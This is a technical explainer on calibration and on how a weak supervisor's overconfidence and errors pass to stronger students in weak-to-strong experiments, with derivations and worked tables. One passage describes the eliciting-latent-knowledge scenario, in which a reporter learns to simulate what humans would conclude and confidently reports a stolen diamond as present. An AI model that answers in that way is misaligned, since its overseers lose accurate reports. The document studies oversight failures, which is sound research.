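# How overconfidence and miscalibration pass from weak supervisors to stronger models

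## What does it mean for a supervisor or a student to be miscalibrated?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. The idea developed in weather forecasting. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bands by their stated probability and counted how often rain followed in each band. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints the table. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, so the forecasts in that band were slightly too low. It takes a long run of dry days after 80% forecasts to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated, because a single dry day could be chance.

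The same check works for an AI model that answers questions and attaches a probability to each answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as calibrated if, of the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is correct. Out of 100 answers at 0.8, 80 should be right. Later work often starts from this definition, which covers only the answer the model picks. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it is weaker than requiring every probability in the model's list to match, but it suits someone who receives one answer and has to decide whether to act on it.

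Many models now learn from labels written by other models, or by people who could not be sure of the answer. A label is the answer that a training example marks as right. Whoever writes the labels is the supervisor, and the model that learns from them is the student. Either can be miscalibrated, because each has a confidence and an accuracy, and the two may differ. Testing whether a supervisor's overconfidence also appears in the student requires a signed measure, which distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

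### Two measures, computed on twenty answers

In an invented example, three models answer the same twenty questions. Each gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and ten with confidence 0.6.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of ten answers at 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Right, of ten answers at 0.6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
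| Overconfidence gap | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Model A has a mean confidence of 0.75 and gets 12 of 20 right, so its gap is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, and it is overconfident. Model B has the same confidences but gets 18 right, so its gap is 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, and it is underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the more common measure in the literature. To compute it, one groups the answers by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, weighted by group size. For A this is ½ × |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.15. B's confidence is below its accuracy by 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, so its ECE is also 0.15. A reader who sees only the last row of the table cannot tell that A is overconfident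 and B is underconfident.

The gap can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Model C is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, so its gap is zero while its ECE is 0.10. On the same answers, ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal when every group errs in the same direction.

Both figures need far more than twenty answers to be reliable. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9, it will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Such chance deviations add up in ECE because it uses absolute values, which cannot cancel, so even a calibrated model shows an ECE above zero on a small test. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that ECE depends on where researchers draw the borders between groups, a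 choice they rarely justify.

### Discrimination and proper losses

Suppose a fourth model gets 15 of the 20 right and states a confidence of 0.75 every time. Its gap and ECE are both zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the five wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The fourth model scores 0.5, Model A about 0.60 and Model B about 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it, and a badly overconfident model can still discriminate well.

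A proper loss takes account of both properties. It is a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by reporting the true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory. The simplest example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer at confidence 0.9 receives a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Stating 0.7 instead would reduce that to 0.21, the minimum. In general, with stated confidence p and true chance q, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so overstating and understating by the same amount increase it equally. Log loss, which is minus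 the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability, but it gives confident mistakes a much larger penalty. It is commonly used to train neural networks, under the name cross-entropy.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) splits the average score over many answers into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy. For Model A the Brier score is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. Model A would have scored better, at 0.240, by stating 0.6 on all twenty questions, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones too weakly to offset its exaggeration. Varying the forecast can also beat keeping it constant, as in the ten real rain forecasts with which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*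 (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have been calibrated. It would have scored 0.42, while the forecaster's varying probabilities scored 0.19. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures.) Resin warns against judging by calibration error alone, because an adjustment can lower it while ruining discrimination.

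### Three places to read a confidence

A weather forecaster writes down one probability, but a language model's probability can be read from at least three places. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the existing methods by which of these they use.

Answer probabilities come directly from the model's output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so on a multiple-choice question we can read the probability of "B" directly. For a longer answer, we multiply the probabilities of its tokens, often correcting for length because longer answers otherwise tend to get lower probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also use a variant called P(True). The model proposes an answer, we then ask it whether that answer is true, and the probability it assigns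 to the reply "True" serves as its confidence.

Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples requires no access to these probabilities. If the model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and seven runs end in the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. The term "self-consistency" can refer to this measure or to a different one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the "self-consistency" score is the average confidence that the model wrote out in the runs that gave the majority answer.

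Verbalised confidence is a figure the model writes as part of its answer, such as "Confidence: 80%". It is the only form of confidence most users see. Because it is text, and the theory of proper losses concerns numerical probabilities, *ConfTuner* (2025) has to adapt that theory to train a model to write the right percentage.

A model's token probabilities and its verbalised confidence can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either may be well calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated. Token probability can also change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) keep the answer fixed and show that its token probability differs between a bare question and a prompt that also asks for a confidence. So the claim that a student is overconfident is incomplete without the kind of confidence and how it was elicited, and a fair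 comparison uses the same kind for supervisor and student.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

An experiment on how miscalibration passes from a supervisor to a more capable student requires a supervisor that makes mistakes and an experimenter who knows the right answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI devised a setup with both in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were worried that people would one day supervise models whose work they cannot evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. In the experiment, a small model takes the person's place as supervisor.

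1. The experimenter splits a dataset in half and trains a small model on the true labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the second half, mistakes included.
3. A larger model, which has already learned from a great mass of text in pretraining, trains on those labels. This is the strong student.
4. A copy of the larger model trains on true labels instead. It serves as the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

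Burns and colleagues applied this to 22 language classification datasets, to chess puzzles, and to predicting which of two chatbot replies a person prefers. Their main measure is the share of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half. Recovery is possible because the larger model may already be able to tell good answers from bad, so that the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. But the training objective rewards imitation, and with unlimited data a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's answers, including its errors.

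That design was mainly meant for studying accuracy, but it also suits calibration. Training on a new task can shift a model's confidence whatever the labels are, and the ceiling helps separate that shift from the effect of the supervisor's labels. If the student and the ceiling, which is trained on perfect labels, both end with a gap of +0.08, the supervisor probably didn't cause the student's gap. Burns and colleagues caution that people's mistakes may differ from those of small models, and that future models may find human mistakes easier to imitate because they represent human behaviour more clearly. This limitation applies to calibration too.

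The supervisor's judgement can reach the student as a soft label or a hard label. If the supervisor puts 0.7 on "yes" and 0.3 on "no", a soft label contains both numbers, while a hard label is just "yes". Hard labels therefore remove the difference between a "yes" held at 0.51 and one held at 0.99. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language datasets and the chatbot comparisons, and hard labels for chess, where the student received only the move that the small model rated most likely.

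A soft label passes on the supervisor's confidence along with its choice, while a hard label passes on only the choice. A supervisor that gives hard labels may still be overconfident, but measuring this requires its own probabilities on test questions. This is difficult with human supervisors, who often just select an answer. Unless someone also asks how sure they are, there is no recorded confidence to compare with the student's.

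### Four possible outcomes

The supervisor and the student take the same test, on questions that neither of them trained on and to which the experimenter has the true answers. Take a supervisor with mean confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.70, hence a gap of +0.10. The student inherits the miscalibration if its own gap is about the same. It amplifies it if the gap is larger with the same sign, corrects it if the gap is closer to zero, and reverses it if the sign flips, even when the new gap is the smaller of the two. Some invented students:

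| Outcome | Student's mean confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Amplify | 0.93 | 0.75 | +0.18 |
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.82 | +0.03 |
| Reverse | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

The student in the "correct" row is more confident than its supervisor, but its gap is smaller because its accuracy rose by more than its confidence did. The gap alone would not show this. Whether two gaps are "about the same" also depends on the size of the test. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 0.8 is uncertain by roughly 2.5 percentage points either way, so a student at +0.12 may well have inherited its supervisor's gap of +0.10 rather than amplified it. If the supervisor was calibrated, the four words do not apply, because an overconfident student must have got its overconfidence elsewhere.

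Miscalibration matters most to people who cannot test for it. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical imaging systems that send low-confidence images to a physician and let the rest through. A hospital that used Model A and reviewed everything below 0.9 would let ten of the twenty cases through. If it took 0.9 at face value, it would expect one error among those ten, but there would be three. The threshold often depends on how bad each kind of error is. Silva Filho and colleagues show that if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, a system should raise the alarm only when its confidence is above 0.8. That rule is sound only if answers at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

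A hospital can have specialists check a sample of cases and compute the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If nobody can reliably mark the work, an overseer can measure the model's mean confidence but not its accuracy. Developers' public reports are little help so far, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in those for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overseer therefore has to reason from how the model learned, starting with how its training objective uses a supervisor's labels.

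## What does a student's confidence measure when another model wrote its labels?

A proper loss rewards a forecaster for reporting the true probability of an outcome, such as rain in Brier's forecasts. For a student in weak-to-strong training, the outcome is the supervisor's label, and the right answer isn't used to compute the loss. A student that minimises the loss therefore reports how likely the supervisor is to give an answer, which can be far from how likely that answer is to be right. The size and direction of the gap depend mostly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. The argument below is a derivation from standard properties of proper losses, not a published finding, although published theorems cover parts of it.

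### From the loss to the average label

Suppose a supervisor labels sentences as grammatical ("yes") or ungrammatical ("no"), and a student learns from the labels. The student cannot tell ten of the sentences apart, so it has to give them all the same probability of "yes". The supervisor labeled eight of them "yes" and two "no". Under a proper loss, the student's best choice is therefore 0.8, which is also the average label if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

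The average is also the best choice for soft labels, where the label can be any number from 0 to 1. Write w for the label, m for the average label among inputs that look alike, and s for the student's output. Then

average of (s − w)² = (s − m)² + variance of w.

The variance is the scatter of the labels around their average, and the student can't change it. The other term is zero when s = m. The penalty for log loss, −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s), is linear in w, so averaging replaces w with m, and the result is also lowest at s = m. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) proves the result for a wide family of losses that includes squared error. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of weak-to-strong training on this result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*.

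Which inputs look alike depends on the student. Call the properties of an input that it can detect and use its features. The central prediction is then

s(x) = E[w(x) | features],

which means that the student's output on an input x is the average of the supervisor's labels over all inputs with the same features as x. Two students with different features can learn different probabilities from identical labels.

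With hard labels, such a student is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster of its supervisor. Of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, the supervisor would give the same answer to 80%. Its mean confidence on new questions therefore equals the rate at which it agrees with the supervisor, and

overconfidence gap = agreement with the supervisor − accuracy.

Checked against the supervisor's labels alone, the student will look calibrated however wrong those labels are.

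*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem in which an AI system guards a diamond. People train part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in place, and they write the training labels after watching video from a camera. They want the reporter to pass on what the system has worked out, but it could instead become a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If people mislabel even one tampered video, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. In the terms used here, the video is among the student's features, and the average label on a convincing fake is "the diamond is there". The human simulator would give that answer with confidence near 1 even if another part of the system had detected the theft.

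Christiano and colleagues add that training might produce the human simulator even if the labels contain no mistakes, since both reporters would then fit them equally well. The average-label formula does not determine which reporter training will produce, because it describes the student on inputs like those in training, and the two reporters differ only on thefts too sophisticated to have appeared there.

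### A supervisor that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the grammar student could have either of two supervisors, each with an accuracy of 0.8. The first follows a false rule that no sentence may end with a preposition, so it marks "no" for the fifth of the sentences that do, although all of them are grammatical. These errors are predictable, because the student can see how a sentence ends and learn to copy the rule. The second applies the correct grammar rules but mislabels a random fifth of the sentences. These errors are unpredictable, because nothing in a sentence shows whether its label will be wrong. Suppose also that the student's features are good enough to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

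If the labels are hard and the supervisor's errors are predictable, sentences that look alike to the student all have the same label. Their average label is always 0 or 1, so the student reproduces the supervisor's answers with confidence 1.0 and is right 80% of the time. If the errors are unpredictable, 80% of the sentences that look grammatical to the student are labeled "yes" and 20% are labeled "no", so it answers "yes" to all of them with confidence 0.8. It likewise answers "no" to all the ungrammatical ones, so it is right 100% of the time.

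A supervisor may instead give soft labels, with 0.8 on whichever answer it favours. Assume that this supervisor is calibrated. If its errors are predictable, the student copies both the answer and the 0.8, so it is calibrated too. If the errors are unpredictable, a grammatical sentence gets 0.8 on "yes" four times in five and 0.2 on "yes" once in five. The student learns the average, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is underconfident because its answer is always right. Averaging counts the supervisor's uncertainty twice, once in the 0.8 and again in the share of labels that favour the wrong answer.

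An overconfident supervisor might put 0.95 on its preferred answer but be right only 80% of the time. A student that can predict the supervisor's errors ends with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.8, while one that can't ends with a confidence of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 and an accuracy of 1.0.

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's errors | Student's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's gap |
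|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Predictable | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Hard | Unpredictable | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Soft, 0.8 | Predictable | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Soft, 0.8 | Unpredictable | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.32 |
| Soft, 0.95 | Predictable | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Soft, 0.95 | Unpredictable | 0.77 | 1.00 | −0.23 |

The supervisor that states 0.95 has a gap of +0.15. Its student inherits exactly that gap if the supervisor's errors are predictable. If they are not, the student is underconfident by more than 0.15. It is still less underconfident than the calibrated supervisor's student, because its own supervisor's overconfidence offsets part of the double counting.

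The two rows for hard labels are the same whether the supervisor's confidence was 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95, because a hard label doesn't include that number. A supervisor's overconfidence therefore cannot pass to the student through hard labels. The student in the first row is overconfident because it could learn the supervisor's mistakes, and it would be just as overconfident if the supervisor had been perfectly calibrated.

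The nearest published result concerns soft labels. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by no more than a term that depends on how much their probabilities disagree. For ECE on a question with two possible answers, the term is √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. As the student's imitation becomes exact, d shrinks to zero and the two calibration errors converge, as they do in the table when errors are predictable. In the row with 0.8 and unpredictable errors, d is about 0.13 if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The student's ECE can then be at most 0.34, and the derivation puts it at 0.32, so the bound is nearly tight there. But the bound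 does not show the direction of miscalibration, so it cannot be used to distinguish an inherited error from a reversed one. The theorem also assumes that every answer has a nonzero probability, which excludes hard labels.

### Both kinds of error at once

Real supervisors presumably make both kinds of mistake. Suppose that the labels are hard, that a share p of all labels are predictable errors, and that a further share r are unpredictable ones. The student copies the predictable errors and corrects the others. It disagrees with the supervisor only on the unpredictable errors, so its agreement, and hence its mean confidence, is 1 − r. It is wrong only on the predictable errors, so its accuracy is 1 − p. The gap is

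(1 − r) − (1 − p) = p − r.

The student is overconfident if it can predict most of the supervisor's errors and underconfident if it can't. The supervisor's total error rate, p + r, limits how far the student's confidence can be from its accuracy, but doesn't determine which is higher.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel here, as they did for Model C. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, with p = r = 0.1. On the 100 that end with a preposition, the supervisor is always wrong, and the student copies it with confidence 1.0. On the other 900, the supervisor makes 100 random mistakes, and the student gets all 900 right with confidence 800/900, or about 0.89. The student's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so the gap between them is zero. But the student is overconfident by 1.0 on the first group and underconfident by 0.11 on the second, so the ECE is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.11 =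 0.2. Every wrong answer has a higher confidence than every right one, so the AUROC is 0, the worst possible value, and an overseer who sent the least confident answers for review would check only correct ones.

It also matters which sentences the random mistakes affect. In that example, they never affect the sentences covered by the false rule. If the supervisor instead entered the opposite of the mark it intended for a random tenth of all sentences, including those, the student's confidence would be 0.9 everywhere. The gap would still be zero, and the ECE would now be zero too, but the student would be wrong about every sentence that ends with a preposition. Its confidence would be the same for that tenth of its answers as for the rest, so a reader couldn't use it to identify the wrong ones.

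Whether an error is predictable depends on the student as much as on the supervisor. A person may mark the same sentence differently on two days, with no pattern for a student to learn from any amount of data. A weak model with fixed weights normally gives the same input the same label every time, but its errors can still look random to a student that lacks the features or examples to predict them. More data or better features could make those errors predictable. Each error that moves from random (r) to predictable (p) raises the gap by twice its share, so if a supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the student's gap could rise from −0.2 to +0.2 as all the errors become predictable. Making the student larger doesn't necessarily have this effect, since Burns and colleagues found that their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

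An overseer also cannot learn p and r from the labels alone. Li and Cai (2026) prove a closely related result in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn by a linear rule and squared loss. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In two of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error. They also construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data and supervisor outputs. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other, and nobody could tell which world they were in without some true labels. Their theorems concern squared error, not confidence, but the obstacle is the same because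 p − r depends on which labels are wrong.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The table assumes that wrong labels are a minority wherever the student is meant to correct them. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) state in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that if the chance of a wrong label is below one half on every input, the best answers to learn from the noisy labels are the same as those from clean ones. Above one half, the student switches abruptly to the wrong answer. If 45% of the labels on a group of similar sentences are wrong, the student is always right at a confidence of 0.55, and its gap is −0.45. If 55% are wrong, it is always wrong at the same confidence, and its gap is +0.55. "Predictable" and "unpredictable" are therefore the ends of a scale, and the student learns whichever answer is in the majority among inputs that look alike.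 The p − r rule still works between those ends if p is the share of questions on which the student repeats the supervisor's error and r is the share on which it corrects one.

Even when label errors leave a student's answers unchanged, they distort decisions that use a confidence threshold other than one half. Menon and colleagues derive how each threshold shifts. Silva Filho and colleagues describe an alarm system with a threshold of 0.8. If a random 20% of its training labels were wrong, it would output 0.68 when the true probability was 0.8, so the alarm should sound at 0.68. With the threshold left at 0.8, the alarm would never sound, because no output of this student exceeds 0.8. Correcting the threshold requires knowing the error rate of the labels.

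Limited capacity can improve a student's accuracy, since copying a mistake may require a distinction that the student can't draw. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the student's improvement over its teacher to its inability to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. But a student that is too limited may also fail to match the average label. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, a simple model whose output is a smooth S-shaped curve. The "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on some scale, and the "yes" cases between −1 and 3. The true probability is 0.5 throughout the overlap, but the best-fitting curve climbs to about 0.8 by the overlap's upper edge, so the model is miscalibrated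 even though it minimises a proper loss.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower the loss. They argue that a large network trained on plenty of data should come near that point, because training would already have made any such simple adjustment. A large student should therefore be nearly calibrated to its supervisor's labels. The agreement rule needs only this calibration, so it can hold even if the student's predictions on individual inputs are far from the average label.

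Training that stops early leaves the student somewhere between its starting point and the average label. This can help a pretrained student, which may already favour the right answer and not yet have learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that when students were much stronger than their supervisors, the students' accuracy could rise and then fall, sometimes within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share of the accuracy gap by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required true labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that a large network stopped in time fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones. That result covers which answer the student picks, not how confident it is. On confidence, *Early-stopped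 neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) shows that simple networks stopped early can come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of the labels they learn from, which means the average label when a supervisor wrote them.

The result for unpredictable errors does not hold when the student memorises its labels, because a network that fits every training label exactly has not averaged them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, changed the label of 30% of the cats in an image dataset from "animal" to "object" and trained a network until it made no errors on the training set. The network then labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects. A student that averaged its labels would have labelled them all correctly. Random mistakes in the labels therefore lead a memorising network to make mistakes on new images, and if its confidence is also near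 1 on those images, it is as overconfident as a student that copied predictable errors.

The loss may not be proper. To help students learn from supervisors with low confidence, Xu and colleagues add a reversed log loss, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. This loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the answer the supervisor rated most likely, whether the supervisor gave it 0.55 or 0.95. In one test on human preference data, a 14-billion-parameter student trained by a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor reached 67.5% accuracy with the reversed loss, compared with 66.0% with ordinary log loss. But a student that fully minimised the reversed loss would give every answer a confidence of 1.0, so its overconfidence gap would equal its error rate.

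## What happens to calibration in weak-to-strong experiments?

Whether a student becomes overconfident depends largely on which of its supervisor's errors it copies. Weak-to-strong experiments have measured that copying in some detail but have rarely measured calibration. Burns and colleagues reported how accurate their students were and how often they agreed with their supervisors, but gave no calibration figures for the students. Yao and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on much smaller models to test their theorem about the student's calibration error, but the theorem as stated is false for ECE. Because ECE has no sign, their measurements also don't show whether the students were overconfident or underconfident.

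### Accuracy gained and errors copied

In a 2023 study, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Even the largest of those models is now far behind the frontier. Students recovered much more of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Labels | Share of the accuracy gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
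|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Soft | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Hard | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Share falls |
| Chatbot comparisons | Soft | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little or no improvement |

On chess, students trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. More recent methods have narrowed the gap between students and models trained on true labels, but *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes it as persistent.

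These accuracy gains have a consequence for calibration that follows from the average-label argument. Suppose a student has learned to match its supervisor's soft labels on average, which is what a proper loss rewards. Its mean confidence then equals the average probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answers. This cannot exceed the supervisor's own mean confidence, because the supervisor gives its highest probability to its own answers. Subtracting the student's accuracy from both quantities gives

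student's gap ≤ supervisor's gap − gain in accuracy.

If a supervisor with a gap of zero is right 60% of the time and its student is right 75% of the time, the student is underconfident by at least 0.15, because the labels don't reflect its improvement at the task.

Burns and colleagues looked at the calibration of the supervisors' labels in passing, while testing whether to discard the less confident ones. They found the labels "typically well-calibrated" but gave no figure. Since the students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, the inequality predicts that the students were underconfident on the language tasks and the chatbot comparisons. To check this, Burns and colleagues would have needed only the students' probabilities on the test questions, whose true answers were already known. The prediction could fail if the students did not come close to matching the labels on average,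 for instance because they had memorised the training examples or because some confidence from pretraining remained after fine-tuning.

The agreement figures show that students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student repeats a wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on all three tasks and at all model sizes.

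For a student trained on hard labels, the gap is its agreement with the supervisor minus its own accuracy, so agreement should be compared with the student's accuracy, not the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues address this comparison only indirectly. They mention that adding a loss term that rewards confidence pushed agreement below the student's accuracy in a handful of language settings, which suggests that agreement was usually higher than accuracy without the term.

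That would not make the students overconfident, because the language labels were soft. Suppose a calibrated supervisor is right 70% of the time, and a student is right 75% of the time and agrees with the supervisor on 85% of questions. If the student learned from hard labels, its gap would be 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.10. If it learned from soft labels, its gap would be −0.05 or lower, by the inequality above. So the form of the labels could determine whether the student is overconfident or underconfident, even when its answers are the same.

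Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw the same trend in the cross-entropy between student and supervisor, so the larger students also moved their probabilities away from those mistakes. This surprised them because a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. The trend could look different with more data.

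Copying also grew during training, so stopping early could raise accuracy. On the chatbot comparisons, this increased the recovered share by about 5 percentage points, a smaller benefit than on the language tasks. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor. Stopping by the true labels recovered about 10 points more, so the supervisor's labels were a poor guide to when the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. If a student first corrects an error and later copies it, its calibration gap grows during training, so a calibration figure from such an experiment means little unless we know when in training it was measured.

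A student that outputs its supervisor's mistakes may still contain better information. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on true labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on base models and 78% on models fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for models fine-tuned on true labels. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the models' outputs were less accurate than the probes.

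### Errors a student can imitate and errors it cannot

A controlled experiment by Burns and colleagues on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, comes closest to directly testing predictable and unpredictable errors. They used one mid-sized model's activations as a fixed list of features. The supervisor and student were both linear classifiers, but the supervisor used only the first k features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce anything the supervisor did. The researchers trained the supervisor on 10,000 examples with true labels, then used it to assign hard labels to another 13,000.

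With these perfectly imitable errors, the students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. The students' agreement with their supervisors was well above the supervisors' accuracy but below 100%, and Burns and colleagues attribute that shortfall to finite data and a light penalty on large weights. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped a random share of them to keep the error rate the same. The students trained on these were far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they took the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features and flipped some at random. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flipping, so it removed the random errors and kept the imitable ones.

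All three results match the derivation's predictions for accuracy. Burns and colleagues plotted accuracy and agreement but not confidence, so the predicted gap of p − r, the share of predictable errors minus the share of unpredictable ones, remains untested in the setting best suited to testing it.

They tested the same idea with fine-tuned language models, using several sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. One set had errors at random, another on the longest prompts, and another on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident. The recovered share varied widely between sets. Students typically didn't reproduce a weak model's errors at first, but learned them later in training. They learned errors on long prompts much faster, since length is easy to detect. With random errors, they often kept improving until the end of training.

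Li and Cai work out how much a linear student's squared error can vary when the supervisor's average squared error is fixed. If the space of possible errors is large enough, the student's error can take any value between what it would be with perfect labels and that amount plus the supervisor's full error.

In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's verdict as someone's opinion, so imitating the supervisor required no skill. The average recovered share fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. If future models find human mistakes as easy to imitate as Burns and colleagues fear, and if people train them on hard labels, the models could become confident in every systematic human error.

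### A bound on the student's calibration error

Yao and colleagues ask how far the student's calibration can drift from the supervisor's if the two models' probabilities stay close. They measure closeness by d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over inputs. For one input, the divergence is the sum over all answers of w log(w/s), where w is the supervisor's probability for an answer and s is the student's.

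Under the theorem, the student's ECE differs from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−d)) when there are two possible answers. The theorem's general form sums the calibration errors of all possible answers, and its limit is 2√(1 − e^(−d)).

Even taken at face value, the theorem gives only a loose constraint. If a student gives 0.66 wherever its supervisor gives 0.8, d is about 0.05, and the theorem's bound on the difference between their ECEs is 0.22. If the supervisor's ECE is 0.05, the student's could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27, or from perfect calibration to severe miscalibration. To guarantee that the two ECEs are within 0.02 of each other, d would have to be no more than 0.0004. Part of the looseness comes from the last step of the proof, which turns d into a difference between probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, would give a bound of √(d/2), which is 0.16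 instead of 0.22 when d is 0.05.

A more serious problem is that the theorem does not hold for ECE, as an example with two inputs shows. The right answer is "no" on input a and "yes" on input b. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both, and it is perfectly calibrated because "yes" is the right answer for half of the inputs given that probability. The student gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 on a and 0.51 on b.

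| | Input a ("no") | Input b ("yes") | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Student | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Mirror-image student | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

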